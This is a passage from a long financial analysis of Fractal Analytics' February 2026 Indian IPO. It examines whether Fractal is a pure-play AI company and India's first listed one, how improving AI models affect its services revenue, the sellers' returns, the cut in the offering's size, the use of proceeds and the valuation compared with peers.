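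One reasonable defence of the broader usage is that data and AI work are hard to separate in practice. The Daily Brief notes that large clients usually prefer one provider for the data, the model and the finished tool, because dividing the work is slow and risky. Fractal could not easily give up data work and keep the AI contracts. On this view, cleaning a manufacturer's sales records is a necessary part of an AI project, and the fees for it should count as AI revenue.

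But if data preparation counts as AI whenever it feeds a model, then other analytics firms such as LatentView and Tiger Analytics are AI companies too, and the label no longer distinguishes Fractal from them. The Daily Brief concludes that Fractal is more of an AI company than most traditional Indian IT firms but is still a services business, which seems about right.

Some press reports on the listing made the stronger criticism that Fractal turned to AI only in 2022. Although Fractal spent most of its history selling statistical analysis, that date seems too late. Everest Group listed data science and AI among Fractal's strengths when it rated specialist providers in 2021. Fractal had also started Qure.ai, which was its subsidiary until April 2022. The date makes more sense for generative AI, which became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year.

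### Was it India's first to list?

Fractal claims in the pricing chapter of its prospectus to be India's "leading" pure-play AI company, not its first. Press coverage used the word "first" as soon as the company filed its draft in August 2025. Outlook Business' *Fractal Files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO* called it the first AI-focused company in India to seek a public listing, and Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO* (2025) said it was aiming to be India's first listed AI company. After the listing, White & Case, the law firm that advised the offering's banks, combined the two ideas, calling Fractal "the country's first pure-play AI firm to be publicly listed".

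LatentView is the main counterexample. It had been listed for more than four years when Fractal listed, and it does similar work. Alpha Spread's *Latent View Analytics Ltd* also records $6 million of confirmed work in generative AI and AI agents, with another $8 million under discussion. These amounts are small, and LatentView has not reported building a foundation model. But if Fractal's data and analytics work counts towards its status as an AI company, LatentView's should too.

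Other listed Indian companies sold AI services or the computing power and hardware used for AI. Coforge, Happiest Minds and Persistent Systems, which Everest Group lists as broad IT firms, offered AI services. E2E Networks rents out computing power and was among the firms installing AI chips for the government in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Netweb builds AI computers in India using NVIDIA's chips. E2E Networks and Netweb were both listed before Fractal, so whether Fractal was first depends on what "AI company" means.

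| Meaning of "AI company" | Does Fractal fit? | Was it India's first to list? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells AI services or AI computing, perhaps among other things | Yes | No. Several IT and computing firms were already listed. |
| Specialises in data, analytics and AI | Yes | No. LatentView listed in 2021. |
| Specialises in data, analytics and AI, and has built its own generative AI foundation models | Yes | Probably |
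| Does only AI work | No | No |

The third definition is the most favourable to Fractal, but Fractal comes first only if a company must both specialise and build foundation models. Tech Mahindra, which listed long before Fractal, was also developing a foundation model for the IndiaAI Mission, and is excluded only because it sells many other IT services. LatentView does specialise, and is excluded only because it has no foundation model. Fractal's claim to be first therefore depends on models that, by November 2026, still belonged to a product business with 4% of its revenue.

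## Do better AI models help Fractal's business or replace it?

Better AI models have probably brought Fractal more work than they have taken away so far, since its existing clients still spend more each year. But these models also let clients do some of the work themselves and let competitors do it for less. A weaker rupee has lifted Fractal's recent figures a good deal, which makes it harder to tell which effect is larger. Investors faced the same question about many technology companies when software shares fell in February 2026, the month of the offering.

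### How a better model creates work

Suppose a food manufacturer wants to use a new AI model to plan its promotions. Engineers have to clean the company's sales records, connect the model to the ordering software, limit what the model can see or change, and test its answers against past results. The planners also have to trust the model enough to use it. Fractal sells help with all of this. Fractal Analytics' *OpenAI and Fractal forge alliance to drive enterprise value through generative AI* lists data preparation, compliance and user adoption among the barriers that companies face.

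Better models increase demand for this work by making more uses of AI worthwhile. In Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Velamakanni told analysts in March that large companies were adopting AI only moderately because it did not yet match human accuracy everywhere. As models improve, AI becomes accurate enough for new tasks, each of which needs its own data and software.

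People could not do some of these tasks well before. Fractal is working with PepsiCo on a system that controls a packaging line with more than 300 adjustable settings, far too many for an operator to balance by hand. A project like this adds to Fractal's revenue without replacing anything the client already paid for.

Everest Group expects spending on DAAI services to grow 16.7% a year, reaching $310 billion in FY30. The part of the market that Fractal could serve would double to $171 billion, according to the draft prospectus reprinted by India Infoline. GEPL Capital's *Fractal Analytics Ltd IPO Note*, which advised clients to subscribe, says companies hire outside specialists because the work is complex, skilled staff are scarce and budgets are tight. But these reasons could weaken if models simplify the work and let clients' own staff do more of it.

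### How the same model takes work away

A good model can write the code that joins the manufacturer's records, build the sales forecast and explain the results. If the manufacturer's analysts can get this by describing what they want in plain language, the company may hire Fractal for a shorter job or not at all. The Daily Brief considers this the most fundamental risk to Fractal's business. It expects Fractal to do less building and more maintenance and oversight as the tools improve.

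The price of a job can fall even when the client still wants outside help. In NDTV Profit's *100x Growth Possible Despite AI Deflationary Pressures* (2026), an April interview, Velamakanni gave the example of a job that once took 100 hours and now takes 10. At an illustrative $50 an hour, a client billed for time would pay $500 instead of $5,000. Fractal would then need ten such jobs to earn what it used to earn from one.

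If the client had instead agreed to pay $5,000 for the finished work, Fractal could keep the saving. But a competitor with the same model could offer to do the next job for $2,000. Charging for finished work therefore delays the fall in price, and prevents it only if competitors can't match the work.

Ashwath Bhat, Fractal's chief financial officer, told analysts in March that output-based contracts had been gaining on time-based ones for seven or eight months and were more profitable. Contracts that tie the fee to the client's business results were still rare. Fractal also plans to use PiEvolve, its machine learning agent, on client projects to get more from each employee. So it is replacing some of its own labour, and the effect on profit depends on how much of the saving clients demand back.

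### What the prospectus told investors

Fractal disclosed the risk that AI could replace its services, but not prominently. According to The Daily Brief, the company acknowledges in its offer document that generative AI is making people more productive through conversational software and "low-code" tools, which let them build programs with little coding. Fractal warns that this could reduce revenue for outside suppliers like itself.

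The five main risks in the short version of Fractal Analytics' prospectus are cyber-attacks, reliance on a few large clients, reliance on four industries, past losses and legal proceedings. An investor who read only that version would not have seen a warning that better AI models could replace Fractal's work. The longer list in the price band advertisement includes the risks that competitors will copy Fractal's AI solutions and that profits will suffer if the company does not keep its staff busy. Better models could cause both, but neither warning covers clients doing the work themselves.

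The offer document also describes delivery bottlenecks that had already occurred. The Daily Brief reports that they came from rate limits, the caps that outside companies set on how much a customer can use models such as Claude and Gemini in a given period. Fractal's own models apparently could not fill the gap. The bottlenecks are also a sign of demand, since Fractal's teams would have reached the limits only by using the models heavily.

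### When the model bill rises

Fractal mainly pays salaries, and it can estimate at the start of a project how many people it will need and what they will cost. Using AI models adds a cost that rises with use. Model makers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, so the bill grows with every document a model reads and every answer it writes. An AI agent that plans, checks its work and retries can use far more tokens than a model answering a single question.

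As a result, a model bill can rise even as models get cheaper. If the price per token halves but a project uses four times as many tokens, the bill doubles. The table shows how that would affect a fixed-price contract. The figures are illustrative, though the original gross margin of 45% is close to Fractal's.

| ₹ million | As planned | Model bill doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Price agreed with the client | 100 | 100 |
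| Staff on the project | 50 | 50 |
| Model use | 5 | 10 |
| Gross profit | 45 | 40 |
| Share of sales, research and office costs | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 15 | 10 |

The extra ₹5 million is 5% of the contract price, but it cuts the profit by a third. Fractal could make up the difference by spending 10% less on staff. If heavier model use let it cut staff costs by 20%, its profit would be ₹20 million, more than it had planned. A bigger model bill therefore reduces profit only if the increase is larger than the savings on staff.

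Fractal's company-wide spending on AI models was still small in FY25. It was only part of the roughly ₹415 million the company spent on cloud computing and communications. Doubling that whole cost would have cut profit before exceptional items and tax by about a fifth, and doubling only the model portion would have cut it by less.

Fractal has avoided this risk on Cogentiq, its AI agent platform. Velamakanni said in March that clients pay Fractal a licence fee or a fee for output, and pay the model maker directly unless they choose one of Fractal's own models. However, products including Cogentiq provide 4% of revenue. On the rest of its work, a shift towards agreed prices means Fractal keeps more of any saving in labour but may also have to absorb more of any overrun in model costs.

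### Velamakanni's case for growth

Velamakanni gave his April interview as the new chairman of Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry. He accepted that AI was reducing the work needed for each project and that the industry's growth was "somewhat muted". He also said entry-level hiring had suffered, partly because of AI. But he argued that technology has always become cheaper and that demand has always grown faster than prices have fallen.

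He estimates that the world needs 1,000 times as much technology as it has now. If AI cuts the effort per unit by a factor of ten, there is still 100 times as much work to do. He repeated the argument in May, this time about software, in Fractal Analytics' *Q4 and FY2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), where he called the 1,000 figure his own estimate.

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate has no date and describes what the world needs, which may be far more than companies will pay for. Spending on DAAI services would take about 30 years to grow a hundredfold at the 16.7% a year that Everest Group forecasts. But the argument could hold with much less than a thousandfold increase. If the effort and price per project both fall by 90%, suppliers' revenue grows as long as clients order more than ten times as many projects. That is still a very large increase, and clients or model makers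 might do much of the extra work themselves.

Velamakanni made a more persuasive point in May, when he said that replacing human time with cheaper machine time was a relatively small opportunity. He expects more to come from work that was impossible before, such as setting the price of every product in real time. Fractal already does projects of this kind, as the PepsiCo example shows, and they don't depend on clients ordering much more of the same work.

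By November, he was saying that models were getting better every week and cheaper every quarter, Business Standard reported. Within a few quarters, he argued, it would be "irresponsible and downright risky" for companies to leave their most important decisions unchanged. A retailer that still set prices by hand, for instance, might lose customers to one whose system responded within minutes.

This is a good argument for buying AI, but the retailer could also build its own system. Velamakanni answers that a model needs a "harness", the software that connects it to a company's data and tools, and that Cogentiq is often better than what clients can build themselves. He has an interest in saying so, both as Fractal's chief executive and as the industry's representative. Product sales are still too small to be much evidence for the claim.

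### Could model makers compete with Fractal?

In March, analyst Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak Securities asked Velamakanni whether clients would prefer agents from the companies that make the leading models. Another analyst, Abhishek Shindadkar of InCred Capital, asked him what would protect Fractal's specialised models from cannibalisation, and whether the model makers might compete for its licence fees.

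Velamakanni replied that Fractal does not try to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic on the underlying models. For each new release, he proposed asking, "should we be excited or should we be scared?" He said Fractal should be excited, because it had designed Cogentiq to improve whenever its underlying model did. He expected some competition from model makers but thought they would need partners who understood a client's industry and could work with that client's private data.

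Clients' private data only partly protects Fractal. A model maker can't copy a client's pricing system without that data, but the client owns the data and can share it with another supplier or its own staff. Fractal's knowledge of how similar companies set prices or manage stock is harder to replace. Staying ahead is also getting more expensive, with research and development spending up 48% in FY26 to ₹212 crore, or 6.4% of revenue.

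More accurate AI models could help or hurt Fractal's business. Fractal designs its systems so that people can approve or correct the output, and Velamakanni expects clients to need less checking as models improve. This should persuade more companies to use AI, but it could also reduce the specialist help they need to use it safely.

The Daily Brief considers Fractal less exposed to AI than ordinary IT contractors, because its work is closer to the client's decisions, but less able to profit from AI than a true product company.

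### Which figures would separate the two effects?

Revenue growth alone can't show which effect is stronger, because new clients or exchange-rate changes can hide lost work. Three other measures help, especially together.

| Measure | If new demand is stronger | If replacement is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue retention | Stays well above 100% | Falls towards 100% or below |
| Revenue per employee | Rises while Fractal keeps hiring | Stalls as prices fall, or rises only because Fractal cuts staff |
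| Gross margin | Holds up without help from the exchange rate | Falls as clients demand discounts or model bills grow |

**Net revenue retention** was 117% in FY26 as a whole and 112% in the quarter to March 2026, the last of that year. It returned to 117% in the quarter to June 2026, according to Quartr's *Fractal Analytics (FRACTAL) Q1 26/27 earnings summary* (2026). These figures support the demand effect, but they appear to be in rupees, and a weaker rupee makes the same dollar payment look larger. In the March quarter, Fractal's revenue grew 17% in rupees but only 10% in constant currency, which removes changes in exchange rates. A similar adjustment would reduce that quarter's retention from 112% to about 105%, which would mean existing clients were spending only about 5% more.

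If clients do start replacing Fractal, technology companies may be among the first, because they have the engineers to do the work. Velamakanni told NDTV Profit (*Can Fractal Analytics Return To 30% Growth?*, 2026) that Fractal's revenue from technology, media and telecom clients was 22% lower in the quarter to June 2026 than a year earlier, while revenue from all other clients grew 35%. In March he had blamed two clients, one that was restructuring and one in Asia-Pacific that was cutting its business with Fractal. He did not say why the second was cutting back, so it is unclear whether AI played a part.

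Fractal says it had just over 5,800 employees in March 2026, so revenue per employee was about ₹5.7 million, up 8% in a year. Most of that rise came from the exchange rate. In constant currency, revenue grew 13% and the number of employees grew about 10%, so revenue per employee rose roughly 2%.

The second half of FY26 was more encouraging. Fractal added only about 80 to 180 employees between September and March, or 1% to 3%, while quarterly revenue grew about 6% in constant currency. AI tools may have helped, or staff hired earlier in the year may have become busier.

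Fractal's gross margin rose from 45.9% in FY25 to 46.8% in FY26. The company defines this as the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of client work. According to Bhat, the weaker rupee added 1.79 percentage points and annual pay rises subtracted 3.04. Output-based contracts, price increases and higher productivity together added 2.18 points, offsetting only about 70% of the effect of the pay rises. Without the change in the rupee, the margin would have fallen to about 45%.

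Pay rises alone explain the pressure on Fractal's margin, so the pressure does not mean that AI was forcing its prices down. But any savings from AI were not yet large enough to cover ordinary wage growth. Bhat's figure of 2.18 points combines price increases with productivity gains, which an investor would most want to see separately. Large productivity gains alongside falling prices would suggest that clients were getting the savings, while increases in both would suggest that Fractal was keeping them.

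## Who sold shares in the offering, and what was the money for?

Existing shareholders, mainly the private equity firms Apax and TPG and a family trust, received 64% of the money. Fractal planned to spend the rest, ₹10,235 million, on debt repayment, research, marketing, offices and possible acquisitions. By the end of June 2026 it had repaid the debt but spent very little on the other plans.

### What the sellers made

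The table shows what each seller sold and its average cost per share, according to Fractal Analytics' allotment notice. The multiple is the ₹900 issue price divided by that average cost, before deducting tax and the seller's share of the offering's expenses.

| Seller | Shares sold | Amount, ₹ million | Average cost per share | Multiple at ₹900 | Part of its holding sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
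| Apax, through Quinag Bidco | 9,787,777 | 8,809 | ₹173 | 5.2 | 31% |
| TPG, through TPG Fett Holdings | 5,000,000 | 4,500 | ₹642 | 1.4 | 12% |
| GLM Family Trust | 5,000,000 | 4,500 | None (gift) | – | 19% |
| Satya Kumari Remala and Rao Venkateswara Remala | 327,777 | 295 | ₹2 | 450 | 62% |

These costs are adjusted for a bonus issue in July 2025, when Fractal gave shareholders four free shares for every one they held. A share that cost ₹3,210 before the bonus therefore became five shares that cost ₹642 each.

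Apax gained about ₹7,116 million on the shares it sold. It had invested in early 2019, so a multiple of 5.2 is a return of roughly 27% a year in rupees. Apax had already sold shares to TPG in 2022. It had also sold about 6% of Fractal privately for $150 million, at a valuation of about $2.44 billion, according to a deal summary on The Legal 500, a directory of law firms. Those shares probably made up most of the July 2025 private sale.

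TPG's return was much lower. Entrackr's *Fractal IPO to fetch over 5X returns for Apax Partners* also puts TPG's multiple at 1.4, or about 8% or 9% a year over four years. The return was lower in dollars because the rupee had weakened. At ₹900 a share, TPG's whole stake before the offering was worth about $432 million, or 1.2 times the $360 million it invested in 2022, assuming it had not bought more shares since.

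The table lists no cost for the GLM Family Trust because the trust received its shares as a gift. Its trustees are Gulu Lalchand Mirchandani and Gita Mirchandani, according to the brokerage Motilal Oswal. Gulu Mirchandani, the founder of Onida, backed Fractal in its early years. StartupTalky's *Gulu Mirchandani’s Early ₹2.75 Crore Bet on AI Turns into ₹2,400+ Crore* says his family controls the trust.

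At ₹900 a share, the trust's stake before the offering was worth ₹23,835 million. If the whole stake came from Mirchandani's original ₹27.5 million, the investment had grown to about 870 times its original value. StartupTalky gives a multiple of roughly 475, which does not match the two amounts in its headline.

Outlook Business describes the Remalas as angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. The figure of 450 times their cost is approximate because Fractal rounds their cost per share to the nearest rupee. The actual cost could be anywhere from ₹1.50 to ₹2.50, which would put the multiple between 360 and 600.

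Apart from the Remalas, the sellers kept most of their shares. Apax, TPG and the trust together still owned about 45% of Fractal after the offering, counting the shares that staff could obtain by exercising options. They had taken some profit but still had many more shares they could sell later.

Apax and TPG had also nominated three of Fractal's nine directors, including the chairman. The company set the price with its banks, so some of the people overseeing the offering represented shareholders who would benefit directly from a higher price. But the funds also had a reason not to push for too high a price, because a poor listing would reduce the value of the shares they kept.

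### Why the founders kept their shares

None of the five promoters, including Velamakanni and Agrawal, sold shares. According to Fractal Analytics, Velamakanni held 8,782,180 shares before and after the offering, and Agrawal held 8,199,050. Velamakanni's stake fell from 5.17% to 4.84% only because the company issued new shares. The founders had already decided not to sell by the time of the August 2025 draft, according to The Mainstream's *Fractal Analytics Files ₹4,900 Crore IPO Draft Papers with SEBI*.

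The founders' refusal to sell is a weak sign of confidence, because the promoters were already short of the 20% they had to commit, and every share the founders sold would have increased the shortfall.

### Why the offering shrank by 42%

The table compares the August 2025 draft with the final version. The draft amounts come from Entrepreneur India's *Fractal Analytics Files ₹4,900-Crore IPO; Plans Global AI Expansion*.

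| ₹ million | Draft, August 2025 | Final, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh issue | 12,793 | 10,235 | −20% |
| Offer for sale | 36,207 | 18,104 | −50% |
| – TPG | 19,996 | 4,500 | −77% |
| – Apax | 14,626 | 8,809 | −40% |
| – GLM Family Trust | 1,290 | 4,500 | +249% |
| – The Remalas | 295 | 295 | None |
| Total | 49,000 | 28,339 | −42% |

The cuts of 20% and 50% match the legal limits. Under SEBI's *Schedule XVI* (2018), part of the regulator's rules on share offerings, a company must file a new draft and pay the fee again if its fresh issue changes by more than 20% or its offer for sale by more than 50%. When an offering contains both, each limit applies separately.

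Fractal went as close to both limits as it could in whole millions of rupees. A 20% cut in the fresh issue would have left ₹10,234.4 million, and Fractal sold ₹10,235 million of new shares. Half of the planned offer for sale was ₹18,103.5 million, and the final amount was ₹18,104 million. Fractal and the sellers almost certainly chose the smallest offering that would not require a new draft and another SEBI review. The final size therefore doesn't show how much they wanted to sell, and some may have preferred to sell even less at a price below that of the 2025 private sale.

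TPG cut its planned sale by ₹15,496 million, by far the largest reduction. It had been the biggest seller but ended up selling about half as much as Apax. The most likely reason is that TPG's gain at ₹900 a share was small, so it had more to lose than Apax by selling before the price recovered.

The GLM Family Trust sold about three and a half times as much as it had planned. TPG and Apax had cut back their sales so much that, without this increase, the offer for sale would have been ₹14,894 million, 59% below the draft, and Fractal would have had to file again. The trust may have sold more to avoid that, or it may have wanted more cash.

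Fractal raised ₹2,558 million less than it had planned, because the fresh issue shrank by that amount and no private sale made up the difference. According to Outlook Business, the draft had allowed Fractal to sell shares worth up to the same amount privately before the IPO. Companies that make such a sale usually reduce the public offering to match, but Fractal's price band advertisement says that none took place.

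### What Fractal planned to buy

Fractal kept the same planned uses for the money after the cut. The table shows the planned amounts and what Fractal had spent by 30 June 2026. The figures come from Fractal Analytics' *Monitoring Agency Report for the quarter ended June 30, 2026* (2026), written by CARE Ratings, a credit rating agency. Fractal had appointed CARE Ratings to check each quarter how it used the money from the fresh issue.

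| Use | Planned, ₹ million | Spent by 30 June 2026, ₹ million |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the US subsidiary's debt | 2,649 | 2,649 |
| Laptops | 571 | 53 |
| New offices in India | 1,211 | 0 |
| Research and development, and sales and marketing "under Fractal Alpha" | 3,551 | 0 |
| Acquisitions, other strategic initiatives and general purposes | 1,611 | 0 |
| Fractal's share of the offering's costs | 642 | 553 |
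| Total | 10,235 | 3,255 |

Fractal used money from the offering to buy new shares in its American subsidiary, Fractal USA, so that the subsidiary could repay its debt. This lowers the group's interest bill but does not fund new products or staff.

The laptop budget comes to about ₹100,000 for each of the 5,722 people Fractal employed in September 2025, enough to replace nearly every computer. Laptops and offices together account for 17% of the fresh issue. Such spending is normal for a company whose main cost is its staff, but readers can learn little from it about Fractal's plans in AI.

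Fractal set aside a final ₹1,611 million, about 16% of the fresh issue, for acquisitions, other strategic initiatives and general purposes. It had promised in its *Abridged Prospectus* to spend no more than 35% on all of these together, and no more than 25% on either acquisitions or general purposes alone, so the final amount was well within those limits. Fractal had not identified any company to buy. General purposes can include salaries, advertising and everyday running costs, so investors could not know how much of this money would go towards growth.

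### How much is for Fractal Alpha?

The largest item, ₹3,551 million, is also the least clear. The prospectus describes it as "Investment in (a) research and development; and (b) sales and marketing under Fractal Alpha". "Under Fractal Alpha" could apply to both activities or only to sales and marketing. IndianStartupNews read it the second way, reporting that the money would pay for research and for marketing Fractal Alpha. Neither the abridged prospectus nor CARE's reports say how much would go to each activity.

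If all of it were for Fractal Alpha, the amount would be very large for such a small business. It would equal five and a half years of the segment's revenue at the FY25 level of ₹644 million, or almost four years at the rate of the six months to September 2025, when revenue was ₹451 million.

The planned timing makes this even harder to believe. Fractal expected to spend ₹1,545 million of the sum in FY27 and ₹2,006 million in FY28. Judging by its revenue and loss, Fractal Alpha cost about ₹927 million to run in FY25. Adding ₹1,545 million in FY27 would have more than doubled that cost in the year when PL Capital expected the segment to break even.

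The narrower reading seems more likely. Fractal as a whole spent about ₹2,120 million on research and development in FY26, so a group-wide research budget could easily use most of the ₹3,551 million over two years. Fractal Alpha would then get only part of the money, for sales and marketing. Still, this item was more than a third of the fresh issue, so buyers had good reason to want a clear statement of whether it would support the main business or a small, loss-making segment.

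### What CARE Ratings has reported

CARE has found no departure from the plan. Its first report, Fractal Analytics' *Monitoring Agency Report for the quarter ended March 31, 2026* (2026), showed that Fractal had used ₹433 million by the end of March, including ₹407 million for the costs of the offering. The only error CARE recorded was that Fractal transferred about ₹1 million too much to its ordinary account, which it corrected in the following quarter.

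Fractal finished repaying the US debt on 21 April. By the end of June it had spent 32% of the money from the fresh issue and had ₹6,980 million left. CARE's reports are useful but limited evidence, because the agency relies on accountants' certificates, bank statements, some invoices and information from Fractal's management, and does not audit the spending.

CARE did not record any delays. Apart from the debt, Fractal had scheduled about ₹3,197 million of spending for FY27 and had spent only ₹53 million of it in the first three months. It may still have been investing in research and offices, because it could pay those costs from its ordinary bank account and later reimburse itself from the IPO money, as it did for the laptops.

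Most of the unspent money, ₹6,947 million, was in fixed deposits that mature on 25 and 26 March 2027, days before FY27 ends. These dates may not show when Fractal expected to spend the money, because it used the money for the US debt ten months before the deposits holding it were due in February 2027.

These deposits earn roughly ₹517 million a year before tax at the rates CARE lists, about 7.4% and 7.6%. That is about a quarter of Fractal's FY25 profit before exceptional items and tax. The interest raises reported profit while the money stays in the bank, without any improvement in the business, but adjusted EBITDA excludes it.

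## Why was the valuation cut, and do Indian investors misunderstand AI?

Buyers in the February 2026 offering paid 19% less per share than private buyers had paid in July 2025, and much less than people familiar with the plans had predicted that August. Velamakanni attributed this to investors not yet understanding AI. That may be part of the reason, but even at ₹900 a share Fractal was much more expensive relative to its profit than similar Indian companies, and it had to sell far more shares than in July. Technology shares fell too late to explain the price, but by the time trading began, their fall had made ₹900 look expensive.

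### From ₹1,110 to ₹900 a share

The July price comes from Apax's private sale of about 6% of Fractal. In its pricing chapter, Fractal lists five transfers that month, all at ₹5,550 a share, or ₹1,110 after adjusting for the bonus issue later that month.

The five transfers total only ₹204 crore because the chapter lists just the last five deals involving Fractal's major shareholders. According to a source quoted in Rediff's *Fractal's Shareholders Raise USD 172 Mn Ahead of IPO* (2025), the full sale came to $172 million, and none of the money went to Fractal. The buyers included WhiteOak Capital Management, Gaja Capital, Neo Asset Management and 22 investors and funds advised by Trust Investment Advisors. The Legal 500 and Rediff both put the valuation at about $2.44 billion.

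In early July, before the private sale, Priyamvada C's *Fractal Analytics to file draft papers for $500 million IPO* (2025) reported that Fractal was planning to list at a higher valuation, above $3 billion. After the company filed its draft in August, The Week's *Fractal Analytics files for Rs 4 900-cr IPO* (2025) put the figure at more than $3.5 billion. Both figures came from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

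A valuation of $3.5 billion was 43% above that of the private sale a month earlier, and would have meant a price of at least ₹1,500 a share, or about 112 times FY25 profit. Fractal had not yet set a price, and nobody is known to have paid that much, so the drop from $3.5 billion is mostly a drop from a hoped-for figure. The ₹1,110 a share that buyers actually paid is a better starting point for measuring the drop.

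Even that price is a limited guide to the company's value. The July buyers bought a small stake, and if they expected a listing above $3 billion within months, they could pay a high price and still hope for a quick profit.

The pricing chapter also compares the ₹900 offer price with ₹304, the cost of preference shares that Fractal converted into 22.6 million ordinary shares in January 2026. Investors paid this when Fractal first issued the preference shares, so it is a poor guide to the company's value in 2026, even though the comparison makes ₹900 look like almost three times what recent investors had paid.

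### Why the dollar figures exaggerate the fall

Fractal had 160,556,718 shares before the offering, according to Arihant Capital's *Fractal Analytic Limited IPO Note* (2026), and sold 11,408,394 new ones. At ₹900 each, the total of about 172 million shares was worth ₹15,477 crore, or roughly $1.7 billion.

Arihant Capital's own figure is ₹3 crore lower because the firm assumes that every buyer paid ₹900. Employees paid ₹815, so Fractal had to issue about 36,000 more shares to raise the same amount. DealStreetAsia's lower figure of ₹14,450 crore ($1.59 billion) leaves out the new shares and is the company's value before it received the new money.

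Fractal's July valuation of $2.44 billion and the $1.59 billion figure are based on different numbers of shares, so the 35% difference between them doesn't show how much value the company lost. Venture Intelligence's *PE-VC Fund Investments* gives the July valuation as ₹20,978 crore, which implies an exchange rate of about ₹86 to the dollar. Dividing that valuation by ₹1,110 a share gives 189 million shares, about 28 million more than Fractal had issued just before the offering.

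The July valuation was "fully diluted", meaning it included shares the company might have to issue later. Most of the extra shares were probably for staff with options. The rupee had also weakened to about ₹91 to the dollar by February, which lowered the dollar value of every share. The table changes one item at a time.

| Step | Shares, million | Price per share | Rupees per dollar | Value, $ billion |
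|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 private sale | 189.0 | ₹1,110 | 86.0 | 2.44 |
| Reduce the price to ₹900 | 189.0 | ₹900 | 86.0 | 1.98 |
| Use the February exchange rate | 189.0 | ₹900 | 90.9 | 1.87 |
| Leave out shares not yet issued | 160.6 | ₹900 | 90.9 | 1.59 |
| Add the new shares | 172.0 | ₹900 | 90.9 | 1.70 |

The lower price accounts for only a little over half of the drop from $2.44 billion to $1.59 billion. At ₹900, an investor who bought in July had lost about 23% in dollars.

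The same difference in counting may explain why a report from late January seems to imply a higher share price than the final one. Verma reported in *Fractal AI Slashes IPO, Valuation in Question* that Fractal still wanted a valuation of ₹18,000 crore after cutting the size of the offering. Adding the new shares to the July count of 189 million gives about 200 million shares, worth ₹18,036 crore at ₹900 each, so Fractal may already have been planning a price of about ₹900. The match could be a coincidence, and Verma's article carries a warning that some of its content may be AI-generated.

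### How expensive was ₹900?

Published estimates of Fractal's price-to-earnings ratio ranged from 62 to almost 110 at the same share price. Fractal's own figure of 67 uses FY25 profit and counts the extra shares that staff options could create. Without those shares, the ratio is 62. Tradejini's *Fractal Analytics IPO* (2026) put the ratio at about 109, and Entrepreneur India's *Fractal IPO* (2026) reported a figure above 100.

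The higher estimates seem to come from doubling the profit for the six months to September 2025. Diluted profit per share was ₹4.09, which doubles to ₹8.18, and ₹900 is 110 times that. Doubling probably makes the shares look too expensive, because in FY25 Fractal made only a quarter of its profit before exceptional items and tax in the first half of the year.

Using profit from the latest twelve months avoids that problem and gives a ratio of about 70. But one-off gains and tax savings increased FY25 profit, and some of them may be included in the twelve-month figure. In the latest half-year, Fractal's net profit was 68% of its profit before exceptional items and tax. Applying that proportion to the twelve months gives a net profit of about ₹1,790 million and a ratio of 85.

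| Profit used | Profit per share | P/E at ₹900 |
|---|---|---|
| FY25, as Fractal adjusts it | about ₹21.10 | 43 |
| FY25, as reported | ₹13.36 | 67 |
| Twelve months to September 2025, as reported | about ₹12.90 | 70 |
| Twelve months to September 2025, keeping 68% | about ₹10.60 | 85 |
| Six months to September 2025, doubled | ₹8.18 | 110 |

The lowest ratio relies on Fractal's "adjusted" profit of ₹3,478 million for FY25. Like adjusted EBITDA, that figure adds back the cost of staff share options and some bonuses and leaves out Qure.ai's losses, so it makes the shares look cheaper than they were. A ratio of about 85 seems the fairest of the five, though it depends on a rough assumption about tax and other deductions.

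On all of these measures except Fractal's adjusted one, its shares were more expensive relative to earnings than those of the most similar Indian companies. Verma put LatentView's P/E at around 48 and that of Happiest Minds, an IT services firm, at about 35. These are among the few figures available from the time, because Fractal published no comparison. Applied to Fractal's reported FY25 profit, LatentView's ratio would give a share price of about ₹640, and Happiest Minds' ratio would give less than ₹470.

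Faster growth could justify the difference, but the brokerage SBICAPS Securities considered the valuation high for a company whose revenue had grown 18% a year between FY23 and FY25. If profit also grew 18% a year and the share price did not move, Fractal's P/E would take between six and seven years to fall from 67 to 22, the level of the Nifty 50 index at the time of the offering. Rising profit margins would shorten that time, and a buyer at ₹900 had to believe that margins would rise.

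₹900 was a low price only compared with what Fractal and its shareholders had hoped to get. Anyone who argues that Indian investors undervalued the company has to explain why those investors were paying more for its profits than for LatentView's.

### What Velamakanni said about investors

"Investors don't understand complexity. They don't like complexity," Velamakanni told the newspaper Mint in an interview published on 5 February, four days before bidding opened (Bhattacharya and Shah, 2026, *AI story not well understood in Indian mkt*). He saw a "huge need" to educate the market about AI because there were few AI stocks. The headline refers to the Indian market, but his quoted words refer only to investors.

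He gave Reuters a more practical reason the same week, in remarks that DealStreetAsia carried. He said advisers had told him to "leave money on the table" because AI was a new category for investors. According to Kapoor, the advice came from the company's bankers and "top fund managers".

Leaving money on the table means pricing shares below what buyers might be willing to pay, so that the shares can rise after listing. This gives investors a reason to take a chance on an unfamiliar company, but the company and the selling shareholders bear the cost. If Fractal's shares were worth ₹1,110, selling 31.5 million of them at ₹900 gave up about ₹660 crore.

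This also helps explain why advice about the price led to a smaller offering. Owners who think the price is too low have good reason to sell fewer shares. At ₹900, the original ₹4,900 crore plan would have meant selling about 54 million shares and giving up more than ₹1,140 crore.

The fund managers who gave this advice had some interest in a low price, because they buy shares in offerings like this one. Their advice shows what they wanted to pay, and perhaps what they thought other funds would pay, but it is weak evidence that Fractal was worth more.

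The two interviews are also in some tension. In one, investors undervalue Fractal because they don't understand it, while in the other, Fractal deliberately sets a lower price to attract them. Both can be true if the discount compensated investors for unfamiliarity. But then the shares should have been a bargain for anyone who did understand AI, and enough informed buyers should have pushed the price above ₹900 once trading began, yet the shares closed below that on the first day.

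### What had changed since July?

The lack of knowledge that Velamakanni cites also cannot by itself explain why the price fell between July 2025 and February 2026, since investors presumably knew at least as much about AI by the later date. A good explanation has to identify something that changed, or a difference between the July and February buyers.

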